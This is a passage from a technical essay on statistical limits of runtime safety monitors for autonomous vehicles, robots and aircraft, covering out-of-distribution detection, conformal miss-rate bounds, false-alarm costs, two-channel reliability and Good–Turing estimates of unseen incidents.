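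On the smaller benchmarks, the interval monitor missed no more violations than the ideal monitor at any threshold, with one exception. In a version of snakes and ladders that hid some of the state variables from the learner, the monitor understated some risks and missed more violations. Hidden variables are hard to avoid on a real street. On the two largest airport models, which had 10,760 and 21,520 states, every method gave estimates far from the ideal. The researchers suggest that violations may have been too rare to learn from.

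### Learning what is familiar

Nobody can write down the states and transitions behind every image a car's camera might record. For such inputs, engineers often use out-of-distribution detection, which raises an alarm when an input looks unlike the system's training data.

Let $P$ be the probability distribution that the training data came from. An input is out-of-distribution if it comes from some other distribution $Q$. The detector gives each input $x$ a score $s(x)$, with higher scores for less familiar inputs, and raises an alarm if

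$$s(x) > \tau.$$

Engineers often choose the threshold $\tau$ so that 95% of familiar inputs cause no alarm. This sets the false alarm rate on familiar inputs to 5% but leaves the miss rate unknown. Setting $\tau$ for a chosen miss rate requires examples of inputs the detector should catch.

Common scores include the distance from the input to the nearest training examples, measured in the neural network's internal representation, and the negative logarithm of the input's estimated probability density. The simplest score is one minus the highest probability that the network gives to any class. Suppose a school bus has a new arrangement of lights, and the network gives 55% to "bus" and 40% to "lorry". The score is 0.45, which triggers an alarm if the threshold is 0.3. If the network instead gives 98% to "lorry", the score is 0.02 and there is no alarm, although this case is more dangerous.

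If the two distributions have densities $p$ and $q$, the best possible score is the ratio $q(x)/p(x)$, which catches at least as many inputs from $Q$ as any other score with the same false alarm rate. But engineers don't know $q$. A score based on $p$ alone may rank inputs the same way as the ratio, but this is guaranteed for every $p$ only if $q$ is constant. Whether $q$ is constant depends on how the engineers describe the input. For example, a density that is constant over speed is not constant over kinetic energy. Two detectors that use the exact density of the same data can therefore flag different inputs if one uses speed and the other uses kinetic energy.

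### Why no detector works for every unfamiliar input

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, show that no detector can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about $Q$. The reason is easy to see with a false alarm rate of 5%:

1. Take all the inputs that cause no alarm and split them into two halves that are equally probable under $P$.
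2. Let $Q$ produce the inputs in one half twice as often as $P$ does, and never produce those in the other half.
3. Let $Q$ produce the inputs that do cause an alarm exactly as often as $P$ does.

$Q$ differs from $P$, but the detector raises an alarm on 5% of inputs from $Q$, the same rate as on familiar inputs from $P$. Raising alarms at random on 5% of inputs would do equally well. This can happen even if the detector is built with exact knowledge of $P$. If $Q$ produces only inputs that cause no alarm, the detector catches none of them.

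For every detector there is a $Q$ that defeats it, but a different detector might catch that $Q$. The construction also relies on every input from $Q$ being one that $P$ could have produced. If the two distributions share no inputs and engineers know exactly which inputs $P$ can produce, an alarm for any other input catches all of $Q$ with no false alarms.

Models trained on one collection of photographs sometimes gave higher densities to pictures from a different collection. Zhang and colleagues think errors in the estimated density are a more likely explanation than overlap. If they are right, better models could fix many of the failures seen in practice, even though the theorem rules out a general guarantee.

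Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, examine what a detector can learn from familiar examples alone. They call detection learnable if the detector's error approaches the lowest possible for its class of detectors as the training data grow. The error must do this for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs under consideration, at a rate that does not depend on the combination.

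Overlap makes this impossible even if $P$ and $Q$ are fixed. Suppose images with low sun make up 20% of familiar inputs and 50% of unfamiliar ones, and the detector cannot tell the familiar low-sun images from the unfamiliar ones. It must then treat all low-sun images alike.

| Share of inputs that are unfamiliar | Familiar images with low sun | Unfamiliar images with low sun | Fewer errors with |
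|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% of all inputs | 5% of all inputs | no alarm |
| 50% | 10% of all inputs | 25% of all inputs | an alarm |

Because the training data contain only familiar images, they look the same in both rows. Whatever the detector learns from them, it will make more errors than necessary in at least one row, and more data of the same sort won't help.

Fang and colleagues also prove that, even without overlap, detection is not learnable if the set of detectors has limited complexity but can accept arbitrarily many different inputs as familiar. Detection without overlap is learnable if there is one familiar class, the number of possible inputs is finite, and the set of detectors contains almost every possible rule.

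In the favourable case, the detector stores every training input and raises an alarm for anything else, so it never misses an unfamiliar input. With 1,000 equally common familiar inputs, about 37% of them cause false alarms after 1,000 training examples, and about 0.005% do after 10,000. But two camera images are almost never identical, so on a street this detector would raise an alarm nearly all the time. A practical detector has to treat similar inputs alike, and that requires an assumption about which differences matter.

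### Unfamiliar inputs and violations

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not be a perfect detector of violations.

| | Vehicle stops for the bus | Vehicle drives past the bus |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | Ordinary bus in good light | Ordinary bus in good light, but the planning software makes a mistake |
| **Unfamiliar input** | Bus with a new arrangement of lights, which the software still recognises | Bus with a new arrangement of lights, which the software takes for a lorry |

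A detector of unfamiliar inputs correctly raises an alarm in both cells of the bottom row, but the alarm in the left cell is a false alarm about the claim. The detector raises no alarm in the top row, so it misses the violation in the right cell.

Let $f$ be the share of violations that involve unfamiliar inputs, $c_U$ the share of those that raise an alarm, and $c_F$ the corresponding share for violations with familiar inputs. Violation coverage is

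$$c = f c_U + (1-f) c_F.$$

Suppose the detector catches 95% of violations that involve unfamiliar inputs and raises an alarm on 5% of familiar inputs, whether or not they are violations. If 30% of violations involve unfamiliar inputs, the detector catches only 32% of all violations, but if 90% do, it catches 86%. A test that reports only the 95% figure therefore does not show what share of violations the detector would catch on the road.

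Collecting more data does not necessarily raise coverage. If developers add thousands of images of school buses to the training data, buses become more familiar and the detector raises fewer alarms near them. Fewer alarms are an improvement only if the vehicle has also learned to stop. The detector may also miss the man holding the stop sign in Koopman's example, because every part of the scene is ordinary and only the combination changes what the vehicle should do.

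### The cost in false alarms

Suppose a vehicle has one violation per 10,000 hours, and its monitor catches every violation but also raises a false alarm every 100 hours. In 10,000 hours there are about 101 alarms, of which one is real. The share of real alarms depends mostly on the false alarm rate:

| One false alarm every | Real alarms, if the monitor catches all violations | Real alarms, if it catches half |
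|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 hours | 9.1% | 4.8% |
| 10,000 hours | 50% | 33% |

Even one false alarm every 100 hours is far fewer than an out-of-distribution detector produces at its usual setting. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so the usual 5% false alarm rate means 1,800 false alarms an hour. To reach one every 100 hours, the detector would have to raise a false alarm on only one image in 3.6 million.

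A higher threshold would do this, but it would also miss more unfamiliar images. Suppose the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images are normally distributed with means of 0 and 3, and both have a standard deviation of 1. At a 5% false alarm rate, the detector catches 91% of unfamiliar images. At a rate of one in 3.6 million, it catches about 2%. Combining several images before raising an alarm helps, but less than it would if the images were independent, because the same glare or odd bus appears in one image after another.

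The number of false alarms an operator can accept depends on what happens after each one. Suppose every alarm makes the vehicle brake hard, and one unnecessary stop in 500 leads to a rear-end collision. The 100 false alarms in 10,000 hours then cause 0.2 collisions on average. If only one violation in ten would have ended in a collision, the monitor prevents at most 0.1 collisions, so it causes more than it prevents. A gentler fallback, such as slowing down, might reverse the result.

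People also stop believing alarms that are usually wrong. The operators at South Texas dismissed a correct display even though it had no history of such errors. They would have had a much better reason to dismiss it if 99 of its last 100 alarms had been false.

Reviewing alarms afterwards takes less work. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each drive ten hours a day would produce about 100 false alarms and one real one daily. At five minutes per alarm, one person could check them all in about eight and a half hours and find the violation. The review would come too late to prevent that violation, but engineers could add an indicator for it or correct the model before the next one.

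## Guaranteed bounds on the share of violations missed

If engineers have recorded some violations, they can use those instead of familiar inputs to set an alarm threshold. Under one assumption about the examples, this provably limits the miss rate, even if nobody knows how good the system's predictions are.

The method comes from conformal prediction, a family of statistical techniques that rank a new case among past ones. Luo and colleagues adapted these techniques to robots and vehicles.

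### Setting a threshold by rank

Suppose a car should warn its driver before another vehicle comes too close. The method uses two scores:

- The safety score $f(Z)$ depends on what actually happens, $Z$. It might be the shortest distance to another vehicle over the next few seconds. The situation is unsafe if this score is below a limit $f_0$.
- The surrogate score $g(Y)$ depends on what the car's software predicts, $Y$. It might be the same distance, but measured in the prediction.

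Only the surrogate score is available in time for a warning. If $w(Y)=1$ means that the system warns, it is $\epsilon$-safe when

$$\Pr[\,w(Y)=1 \mid f(Z)<f_0\,] \ge 1-\epsilon.$$

For the claim that *the car stays at least $f_0$ away from other vehicles*, the left-hand side is the violation coverage.

To build such a system, engineers collect $n$ past situations that turned out to be unsafe and record their surrogate scores. For each new situation, the system then does the following:

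1. It counts how many of the $n$ recorded scores are lower than the new one, breaking ties at random.
2. It adds one to this count and divides by $n+1$ to get $q$.
3. It warns if $q \le 1-\epsilon$.

A high $q$ means that the new situation looks safer than almost all the ones that turned out badly.

The guarantee assumes that the past examples and the next case are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. If the next case turns out to be unsafe, it is one of $n+1$ unsafe cases, and its score is equally likely to have any rank among them, from lowest to highest. So $q$ takes each of the values $1/(n+1), 2/(n+1), \dots, 1$ with equal probability.

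With 19 unsafe examples and $\epsilon$ at 5%, the system misses the new situation only if that situation has the highest score of all 20, which has a probability of 1 in 20, or 5%. With 999 examples, the same rule gives 0.1%. Luo and colleagues' general result adds $1/(n+1)$ to allow for rounding, so under it a 5% limit needs slightly more than 19 examples. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) counts the ranks exactly, and by that count 19 are enough.

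This argument holds regardless of the quality of the predictions, but poor predictions lead to false alarms, as do too few examples. Luo and colleagues prove that any warning rule based only on the order of the scores has a false alarm rate of at least $1-(n+1)\epsilon$. With nine examples and a 5% limit on misses, the system must warn in at least half of all safe situations. With 50 examples and a 0.1% limit, it must warn in at least 94.9% of them.

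### Testing a finished monitor

Proving a limit for a monitor that already exists takes more examples. Suppose engineers test a monitor on 30 new violations and it catches them all. If its true miss rate is $m$, the probability of this result is $(1-m)^{30}$, which is 5% when $m$ is about 9.5%, so that is the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate. If the monitor catches 59 violations without a miss, the limit falls below 5%. The general inequality that Luo and colleagues use for comparison would require about 600, which is more than necessary for a monitor that has missed nothing.

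Conformal calibration needs only 19 examples of violations because its guarantee is weaker. Its 5% miss rate is an average over the different sets of examples that could have been collected. If many teams each collected 19 violations and set a threshold at the highest score, their monitors would miss 5% of violations on average, but some teams would happen to collect examples that are easy to detect and set their thresholds too low. If the examples are independent and no scores are tied, the chance that a team's monitor has a true miss rate above $m$ is $(1-m)^{19}$.

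| Violations used to set the threshold | Average miss rate | Chance that the true miss rate is above 5% | Miss rate that one monitor in 20 exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 5% | 38% | 14.6% |
| 30 | 3.2% | 21% | 9.5% |
| 59 | 1.7% | 5% | 5% |

The 9.5% appears again in the row for 30 examples, as the upper confidence limit for a monitor whose average is 3.2%. The upper limit matters more to an operator who installs the same monitor in every vehicle, because one unlucky calibration would affect the whole fleet.

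### Driving, grasping and flight tests

Luo and colleagues tested their method on two collections of recorded driving, one with 952 scenes of 20 seconds from Boston and Singapore and the other with about 16,000 scenes of 25 seconds. An existing program predicted the paths of other road users. The safety score was a distance that treated vehicles directly ahead as closer than vehicles to the side. Paths within a scene are correlated, so the researchers used only one from each. They had 50 to 70 unsafe examples for calibration in the first collection and about 50 in the second. They averaged the results over 100 random splits.

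The average miss rate stayed within the proven limit, and the false alarm rate in the first collection was generally well below 1%. Luo and colleagues call the variation in miss rate between splits very low, but their reported variance of 0.0019 for $\epsilon = 4\%$ corresponds to a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points, which is larger than $\epsilon$ itself. Small test sets probably explain part of this spread, and chance variation in calibration also contributes.

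They also tested a system that warns when a robot arm is about to fail to pick up an object. The surrogate score was a neural network's estimate of the probability of success. At $\epsilon = 5\%$, the system missed 5% of failures and gave false alarms on 11% of successful grasps. At $\epsilon = 10\%$, it missed 10% of failures and gave false alarms on 4% of successful grasps. When the researchers replaced the network's estimate with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within its limit, but the false alarm rate rose to between 90% and 95%.

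Feldman and colleagues applied the same idea to test flights of aircraft whose exact behaviour is still uncertain. In their simulation, the pilot pushes the rudder one way for a second and then the other way for a second. A run becomes unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g, and the alarm counts as a catch only if it comes at least a quarter of a second before that. A person needs about that long just to start reacting, so a real pilot would probably want more warning.

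Their monitor predicts the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead and compares the prediction with states from past runs. It gives a low score when the prediction is closer to the nearest unsafe example than to the nearest safe one. They calibrated the monitor separately on ten datasets, each with 50 unsafe runs, and tested it on 500 trajectories. Its average miss rate stayed below the limit at the settings they tried. A simpler score, based directly on the predicted sideways acceleration, produced fewer false alarms, but its miss rate slightly exceeded the limit. Feldman and colleagues attribute the excess to the small number of datasets. They designed their own score for cases where nobody can write down such a simple safety rule.

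In all these experiments, the test cases came from the same source as the calibration examples. A theorem guarantees the limit on misses under that condition, so the useful new result is the false alarm rate. A test flight would meet the condition only if the real aircraft behaved like one drawn at random from the simulator's range of aircraft.

### What the average can hide

A monitor can meet a 5% limit on its miss rate and still miss every violation of one kind. Of the 1,000 school-bus violations described earlier, 10 were near-collisions. A monitor that missed all 10 of these and 40 other violations would have a miss rate of exactly 5%.

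Engineers can avoid this by calibrating a separate threshold for each kind of violation. The method already handles safe and unsafe situations separately, and Luo and colleagues suggest extending this to factors such as rain. But each kind then needs its own examples. The 10 near-collisions would support a limit of 1 in 11, or about 9%. A 5% limit would take 19 examples per kind, or 190,000 if there were 10,000 kinds. The monitor must also select the right threshold, which is difficult when the vehicle has mistaken a bus for a lorry.

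A guarantee for every individual situation would be better still, but without further assumptions it would require an almost constant alarm:

1. Take a harmless situation that makes up one in a million of those the vehicle meets, and suppose engineers calibrate the monitor on 1,000 recorded situations.
2. Imagine a second world that differs only in that this one situation is a violation.
3. The chance that the situation appears in the records is at most 0.1%, so the records almost always look the same in both worlds.
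4. If the monitor promises at least 95% coverage of every situation in every possible world, it must warn with at least 95% probability in the second world.
5. It must therefore warn with at least 94.9% probability in the first world, where the situation is harmless.

The same argument applies to every rare situation, and almost every exact situation on a street is rare. Engineers can avoid this problem by assuming that similar situations carry similar risks, but then the guarantee depends on their choosing the right kind of similarity.

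Misses can also come in groups, because the guarantee requires each new violation to be exchangeable with the calibration examples but allows the new violations to depend on one another. Suppose a fleet has 20 violations a day and the indicators miss one a day on average. They might miss one on most days, or none for 19 days and then all 20 on an evening with low sun. Both patterns have a 5% miss rate. Luo and colleagues argue that individual drivers need not worry much about this, because most will never have more than one collision. They accept that a company with a large fleet may find the guarantee less reassuring.

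### Violations unlike the examples

These bounds assume that engineers have examples of violations and that future violations will resemble them. In an open world, some will be of new kinds. If new kinds make up 10% of violations and the monitor misses them all, a 5% miss rate on the rest becomes $0.9 \times 5\% + 10\% = 14.5\%$ overall, almost three times the guaranteed rate. Using 999 examples instead of 19 would lower the 5% to 0.1%, but the overall miss rate would still be about 10.1%. The monitor might catch some of the new kinds, but the calibration doesn't guarantee that it will.

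The way engineers collect examples can cause the same problem even if nothing changes on the road. Suppose an operator learns of school-bus violations only through the two indicators from earlier, which catch 71% of them, so violations involving unrecognised buses or hidden signals never enter the collection. A monitor calibrated on this collection has a 5% limit on its miss rate for violations like those collected, but no limit for the other 29%. If it misses all of those and 5% of the rest, its overall miss rate is about 33%. To avoid this, the operator would need another way to find violations, such as having people review a random sample of trips.

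Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, give a limit that allows for changed conditions. Let $P$ be the probability distribution of the violations used for calibration and $P'$ the distribution in operation. The total-variation distance $\mathrm{TV}(P,P')$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. A miss is such an event, so changing from $P$ to $P'$ cannot raise its probability by more than this distance. With $n$ examples and a chosen risk $\delta$,

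$$\text{miss rate} \;\le\; \delta + \frac{1}{n+1} + \mathrm{TV}(P,P').$$

In the example with 10% new kinds, the distance is 10% if the mix of the other violations is unchanged. If the first two terms add up to 5%, the limit is 15%, just above the 14.5% calculated directly.

Sinha and colleagues tested their monitor on a simulated aircraft taxiing down a runway. A neural network trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings estimated the aircraft's position using a camera. During the tests, rain, snow or darkness could make the network's estimates unreliable. A violation in this experiment was an estimate that was wrong by more than a set amount. When the monitor raised an alarm, the aircraft braked to a stop without using the camera. The controller used a planning method called model predictive control (MPC) to choose each movement so that a safe stop remained possible.

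Camera images within a run are strongly correlated, so Sinha and colleagues used only the first moment in each run when the estimate became unreliable. They calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900. The miss rate stayed within the limit at every setting, with hardly any unnecessary stops even at a 5% limit. With a 10% limit, no aircraft left the runway in the runs they show. Over 80% of the aircraft that stopped after an alarm would otherwise have failed.

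The neural network had not been trained on the bad weather, but the monitor's calibration runs included the same mix of weather as the tests. The researchers also collected the calibration data with the same controller, using a perfect monitor that had access to the true position. Under these conditions, the distance is zero.

In an open world, the distance is unknown. Measuring it would require a representative sample of violations in operation, including the ones the monitor misses. Even a representative sample might be too small. If there are 10,000 equally common kinds of violation, two samples of 50 will probably have no kind in common, even though the underlying mix of violations is the same. An engineer comparing the samples could easily conclude that the distance was close to 100%. A measurement made this year also would not cover next year's buses or software. Sinha and colleagues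 acknowledge that nobody can bound the distance tightly without further assumptions.

The distance can also be much larger than the change in the miss rate. If a school district repaints all its buses, every camera image of a violation may be one that could not have occurred before, which would make the distance between the old and new images 100%. But if the paint doesn't affect the monitor's scores, the miss rate stays the same.

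### Adjusting the threshold after each outcome

Some conformal methods do without exchangeability by changing the threshold as outcomes come in. Luo and colleagues list work of this kind by Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès among the directions for future research. A simple version shows what such a method needs. Suppose the surrogate scores lie between 0 and 1 and the monitor raises an alarm when the score is below a threshold $\theta$. After each violation, the operator changes $\theta$ using a step size $\eta$:

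- If the monitor missed the violation, the operator raises $\theta$ by $\eta(1-\epsilon)$.
- If the monitor caught it, the operator lowers $\theta$ by $\eta\epsilon$.

After $T$ violations, adding up all the changes gives

$$\text{share missed} = \epsilon + \frac{\theta_{\text{end}}-\theta_{\text{start}}}{\eta T}.$$

The threshold cannot rise far above 1, because above 1 the monitor catches every violation and the threshold comes back down. With $\epsilon$ at 5% and a step size of 0.1, the monitor therefore misses at most about 6.1% of 1,000 violations. This bound holds for any sequence of violations, even if new kinds appear or conditions change.

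The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so the monitor may miss several violations before it adapts. If the threshold is 0.5 and a new kind of violation always scores 0.9, the monitor misses the first five before the threshold rises enough to catch one. In a fleet with one violation a day, the monitor would miss violations for five days.

A more serious difficulty is that the operator has to find out about every miss. If the operator hears only about violations that raised an alarm, every recorded outcome is a catch and lowers the threshold by 0.005, which adds up to 0.5 after 100 catches. The monitor misses more and more violations while its record shows no misses, and the threshold keeps falling until the alarms stop.

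The method can work well where somebody eventually learns every outcome. For example, a warehouse robot that drops a box will leave evidence of it, but a vehicle that mistakes a school bus for a lorry may not.

### Calibration on successful runs

Because failures are scarce in many applications, engineers often calibrate on successful runs instead. The ranking argument still works, but it then limits the false alarm rate rather than the share of violations missed. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for robots that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Its detector scores each moment of a run and raises an alarm if the score rises above a threshold that changes over time. The paper trains the detector on both successful and failed runs but sets the threshold from successful ones. If a new successful run is exchangeable with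 the runs used to set the threshold, the chance that it causes a false alarm is at most a chosen level $\alpha$.

The calibration does not limit how many failures the detector misses. Park and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that cause no alarm. On tasks the detector had not seen in training, it reached 83% in one simulated benchmark and 71% in another, averaged over $\alpha$ values of 15%, 20% and 25%. If the actual false alarm rate was 20%, the detector missed about 13% of failures in the first benchmark and 37% in the second. On a real robot arm, balanced accuracy was 91% and 97% on two sets of unseen tasks. These results are good compared with the other detectors in the study, but they were measured on particular tasks and the conformal guarantee does not cover them.

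Anyone reading that a monitor has a "conformal guarantee" should therefore check which runs the engineers used for calibration.

### A monitor that may be perfect

Another way to limit misses is to make the monitor simple enough that it might have no faults. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) developed the mathematics for this in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to plausibly claim that it had no faults. Assessors required it to fail on no more than one in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor must shut down). The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

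Engineers cannot just multiply two ordinary systems' failure probabilities to get the probability that both fail. Suppose 1% of demands are difficult, and each system fails on 10% of the difficult ones and none of the rest. Each system then fails on one demand in 1,000. If their failures on difficult demands are independent, both fail on one demand in 10,000, rather than the one in a million given by multiplying their overall failure probabilities.

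Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by using the probability that the simple system is imperfect instead of its failure rate. A perfect system never fails, however long it runs. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the complex system A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and $p_B$ the probability that the simple system B is imperfect.

1. The reactor stays unprotected only if A and B both fail.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect, so this requires A to fail and B to be imperfect.
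3. Assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.
4. Whether B is perfect is a fact about B as a whole. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are known, a failure of A on one demand gives no information about it, so the two probabilities can be multiplied.

$$P(\text{both fail}) \le p_A \times p_B.$$

In practice, assessors don't know the two probabilities, and their beliefs about them may be connected. If A fails during testing, they may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, which would also cast doubt on B. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability $C$ for faults that affect both systems, making their limit approximately $C + p_A p_B$. If $C$ is $10^{-5}$, $p_A$ is $10^{-3}$ and $p_B$ is $10^{-2}$, the limit is about $2 \times 10^{-5}$. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ were both $10^{-4}$, their product would be $10^{-8}$, but the limit would still be about $10^{-5}$ because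 of $C$.

Littlewood and Povyakalo, in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, also deal with uncertainty about the two numbers, using the rule "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that $p_A$ is below $10^{-4}$ and 90% confident that $p_B$ is below $10^{-4}$ can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below $10^{-8}$.

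The bound also applies to a monitor that watches a working system, such as the fuel system of an aircraft. If the working system fails at a rate $F_A$, the rate of undetected failures is at most

$$M + F_A \times p_B,$$

where $M$ is the rate of undetected failures caused by parts that the system and its monitor share, such as sensors. Apart from these, the expected miss rate is at most $p_B$.

A 1% miss rate of this kind means there is at least a 99% chance that the monitor misses nothing, and at most a 1% chance that it has a fault that might make it miss every violation. If a whole fleet uses the same monitor, either all the vehicles have the fault or none do. By contrast, a conformal limit of 1% allows some misses even when everything works as planned.

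Assessors also need a different kind of evidence to estimate $p_B$. They use proofs, inspections and tests of the monitor, and don't need to collect violations. A single failure in the final tests disproves perfection, and the developers must then replace the monitor. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of $p_B$ between $10^{-2}$ and $10^{-4}$ credible for a thoroughly verified system. However, they admit that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities, so these values are expert judgements rather than measured frequencies.

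### Perfect for its own specification

A monitor is perfect if it always detects the condition its designers specified, even if they chose the wrong condition. Littlewood and Rushby give the example of American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, when an Airbus A300 stalled and rolled violently. An onboard monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as impossible, and therefore as a sign that the aircraft's data connection had failed. The roll rates were real, but the monitor worked exactly as specified and triggered a reset, which blanked the main instrument displays for a while as the pilots were trying to recover.

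Designers can also block a correct warning by adding conditions to it. In 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because their feed tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling the fuel pumps could not send its commands. A separate device detected the low fuel levels, but the warning system discarded its signal unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers did this to prevent false alarms. They recommend monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier. More generally, they advise taking the monitored conditions from the claims in the safety case, because software can meet its detailed requirements while the aircraft is in danger.

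Engineers cannot simply include the choice of condition in the probability of perfection, because a condition's accuracy varies from case to case. For example, "roll rate above 40 degrees per second" may indicate a data fault correctly on most flights and wrongly on others. Engineers therefore have to measure how often the condition is right.

Suppose a monitor combines the two school-bus indicators and has a 1% chance of being imperfect. Even a perfect version would miss the 29% of violations in which the vehicle fails to recognise the bus or detect its signals. In the worst case, an imperfect version misses every violation, so the expected miss rate is at most $29\% + 0.01 \times 71\%$, or about 29.7%. Further proofs about the monitor's code could lower this bound by only about 0.7 percentage points.

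## Estimating violations that have not been seen

In the school-bus example, 29% of violations escape both indicators, but calculating that figure requires a full breakdown of the violations, which no real operator has. Real operators have only the alarms, the periods without alarms, and any violations people found by other means. Statisticians can estimate from such records how many violations are missing, as long as the missing ones had some chance of being recorded.

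### What a quiet indicator shows

Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that a claim is false this month. Its indicator has 50% violation coverage and a 2% chance of a false alarm if the claim is true. Let $p$ be the prior probability that the claim is false, $c$ the coverage and $f$ the chance of a false alarm. If the month passes without an alarm, the earlier formula, extended to allow for false alarms, gives

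$$P(\text{claim false} \mid \text{no alarm}) = \frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c)+(1-p)(1-f)} = \frac{0.05}{0.05+0.882} \approx 5.4\%.$$

With 90% coverage, the probability falls to about 1.1%. The false alarm rate has little effect, since raising it from 2% to 10% would only increase the 5.4% probability to 5.8%.

Further months without an alarm lower the probability that the claim is false only if the indicator has a new chance to detect the violation each month. Suppose the claim is either true throughout or false throughout, and ignore false alarms. The table compares two indicators that both have 50% coverage. The first has a 50% chance each month of detecting any given violation. The second always detects half the ways in which the claim can be false and never detects the rest.

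| Quiet months | Claim false, if the indicator has an even chance each month | Claim false, if it never detects half the ways |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 5.3% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 5.3% |

An operator who has seen only ten months without a violation cannot tell which kind of indicator is installed. The school-bus indicators are mostly of the second kind, because a vehicle that mistakes a school bus for a lorry today will probably make the same mistake next month.

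### Two methods that learn from operation

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, by Benjamin Herd and colleagues, counts each video frame in which the indicator detects no violation as one success for the safety claim. A claim that starts with 0.8 belief and 0.2 uncertainty, equivalent to eight successes, reaches 0.98 belief after 100 such frames. The calculation does not account for coverage, so belief would rise to 0.98 even if the indicator could detect nothing, in which case Bayes' rule would leave belief unchanged.

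This matters less in their simulation, where the indicator has the cones' true positions. Even there, some frames count as successes without showing much. A frame in which the software misses four cones out of ten is a success because the miss rate is below the threshold of one half. A frame with no cones in range is also a success, so ten such frames add as much belief as ten frames full of correctly detected cones. Herd and colleagues say that their method depends on accurate data collection, but they don't show how to give less weight to frames with no recorded violation when some violations go unrecorded. Trust discounting, an operation in subjective logic, might do this. They mention it for doubts about priors and models but leave it out of scope.

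Denney and Pai estimate the reliability of a safety mechanism by adding up its successes and failures. For the mechanism that switches off the taxiing aircraft's neural network, four recorded failures in ten operations lowered the estimate from 24/32 (75%) to 30/42 (about 71%). They calculate the six new successes by subtracting recorded failures from operations, so an unrecorded failure counts as a success. If the operator had recorded only two of the four failures, the estimate would have risen to 32/42 (about 76%).

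Denney and Pai guard against one way of undercounting failures by insisting on the original definition of a failure even when operators relax a safety mechanism to free the runway sooner. An operation that satisfies only the relaxed rule still counts as a failure.

Their example also seems to count operations that did not need the mechanism as successes for it. In a later step, they estimate how often obscured runway markings make the mechanism necessary. They assume the markings were obscured in the four operations with a failure and in none of the other six. Under that assumption, leaving out the six operations that did not need the mechanism gives 24/36, or about 67%.

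An operator who knew the coverage could correct for missed failures. With 50% coverage, two recorded failures suggest about four in total. But neither paper estimates coverage, and an operator cannot calculate it from an indicator's record alone.

### The chance that the next incident is of a new kind

A record of past incidents does contain some information about kinds that have yet to appear in it. The statistician I. J. Good published a way to extract this information in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose an operator has recorded 200 incidents, and 37 kinds of incident have occurred exactly once. If $f_1$ is the number of kinds seen once and $n$ the number of incidents, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next incident is of a new kind is

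$$\frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{37}{200} = 18.5\%.$$

The reason is that 37 of the 200 incidents are the only ones of their kind in the record. If any of these had come last, the other 199 would have included no incident of its kind. If 15 kinds have occurred exactly twice, a common approximation gives the estimate a standard error of about four percentage points.

The estimate rests on three assumptions:

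- The incidents are independent draws from a mix that does not change. If 20 incidents come from one evening of low sun, they look like 20 repeats of a common kind and make the estimate too low.
- Reviewers sort incidents into sensible kinds. If they describe each incident in full detail, all 200 are unique and the estimate is 100%. If they call everything "driving error", it is 0%.
- Every kind of incident can get into the record.

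When these assumptions are true, developers can use the estimate to tell whether rare kinds make up a large share of problems. In both of the towns compared earlier, developers see about 100 problems in their first 1,000 trips. In the town with 10,000 kinds of problem, about 99 of these are of a kind seen only once, so the estimate is about 99%. In the town with ten kinds, nearly every kind has occurred several times, so the estimate is close to zero.

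Missed violations break the assumption about recording. For example, the record from the two school-bus indicators contains only 10 near-collisions and 700 clean passes. Neither kind has occurred exactly once, so the estimated chance of a new kind is 0%. This is a good estimate for the next *recorded* violation, but 29% of violations on the road are of two kinds that this record will never contain.

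### Software tests, driving scenarios and sensor data

Recording is easier for software testers, because they run every test themselves and can observe what the program does. *STADS* (2018), by Marcel Böhme, applies the estimate to fuzzing, in which a program generates millions of random test inputs. A "species" is a path through the tested program, together with whether the program crashed. If no input has caused a crash so far, any crash would be a new species, so the chance that the next input reveals a new species is an upper bound on the chance that it causes a crash. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) gives the same bound for errors in general.

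Böhme's main example is a fuzzer testing a library that reads image files:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tested | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated new paths per million inputs | 7 | 0.8 |

Between the two readings, the fuzzer found about 150 new paths in 61 million inputs, or about 2.5 per million. This rate lies between the two estimates, as expected.

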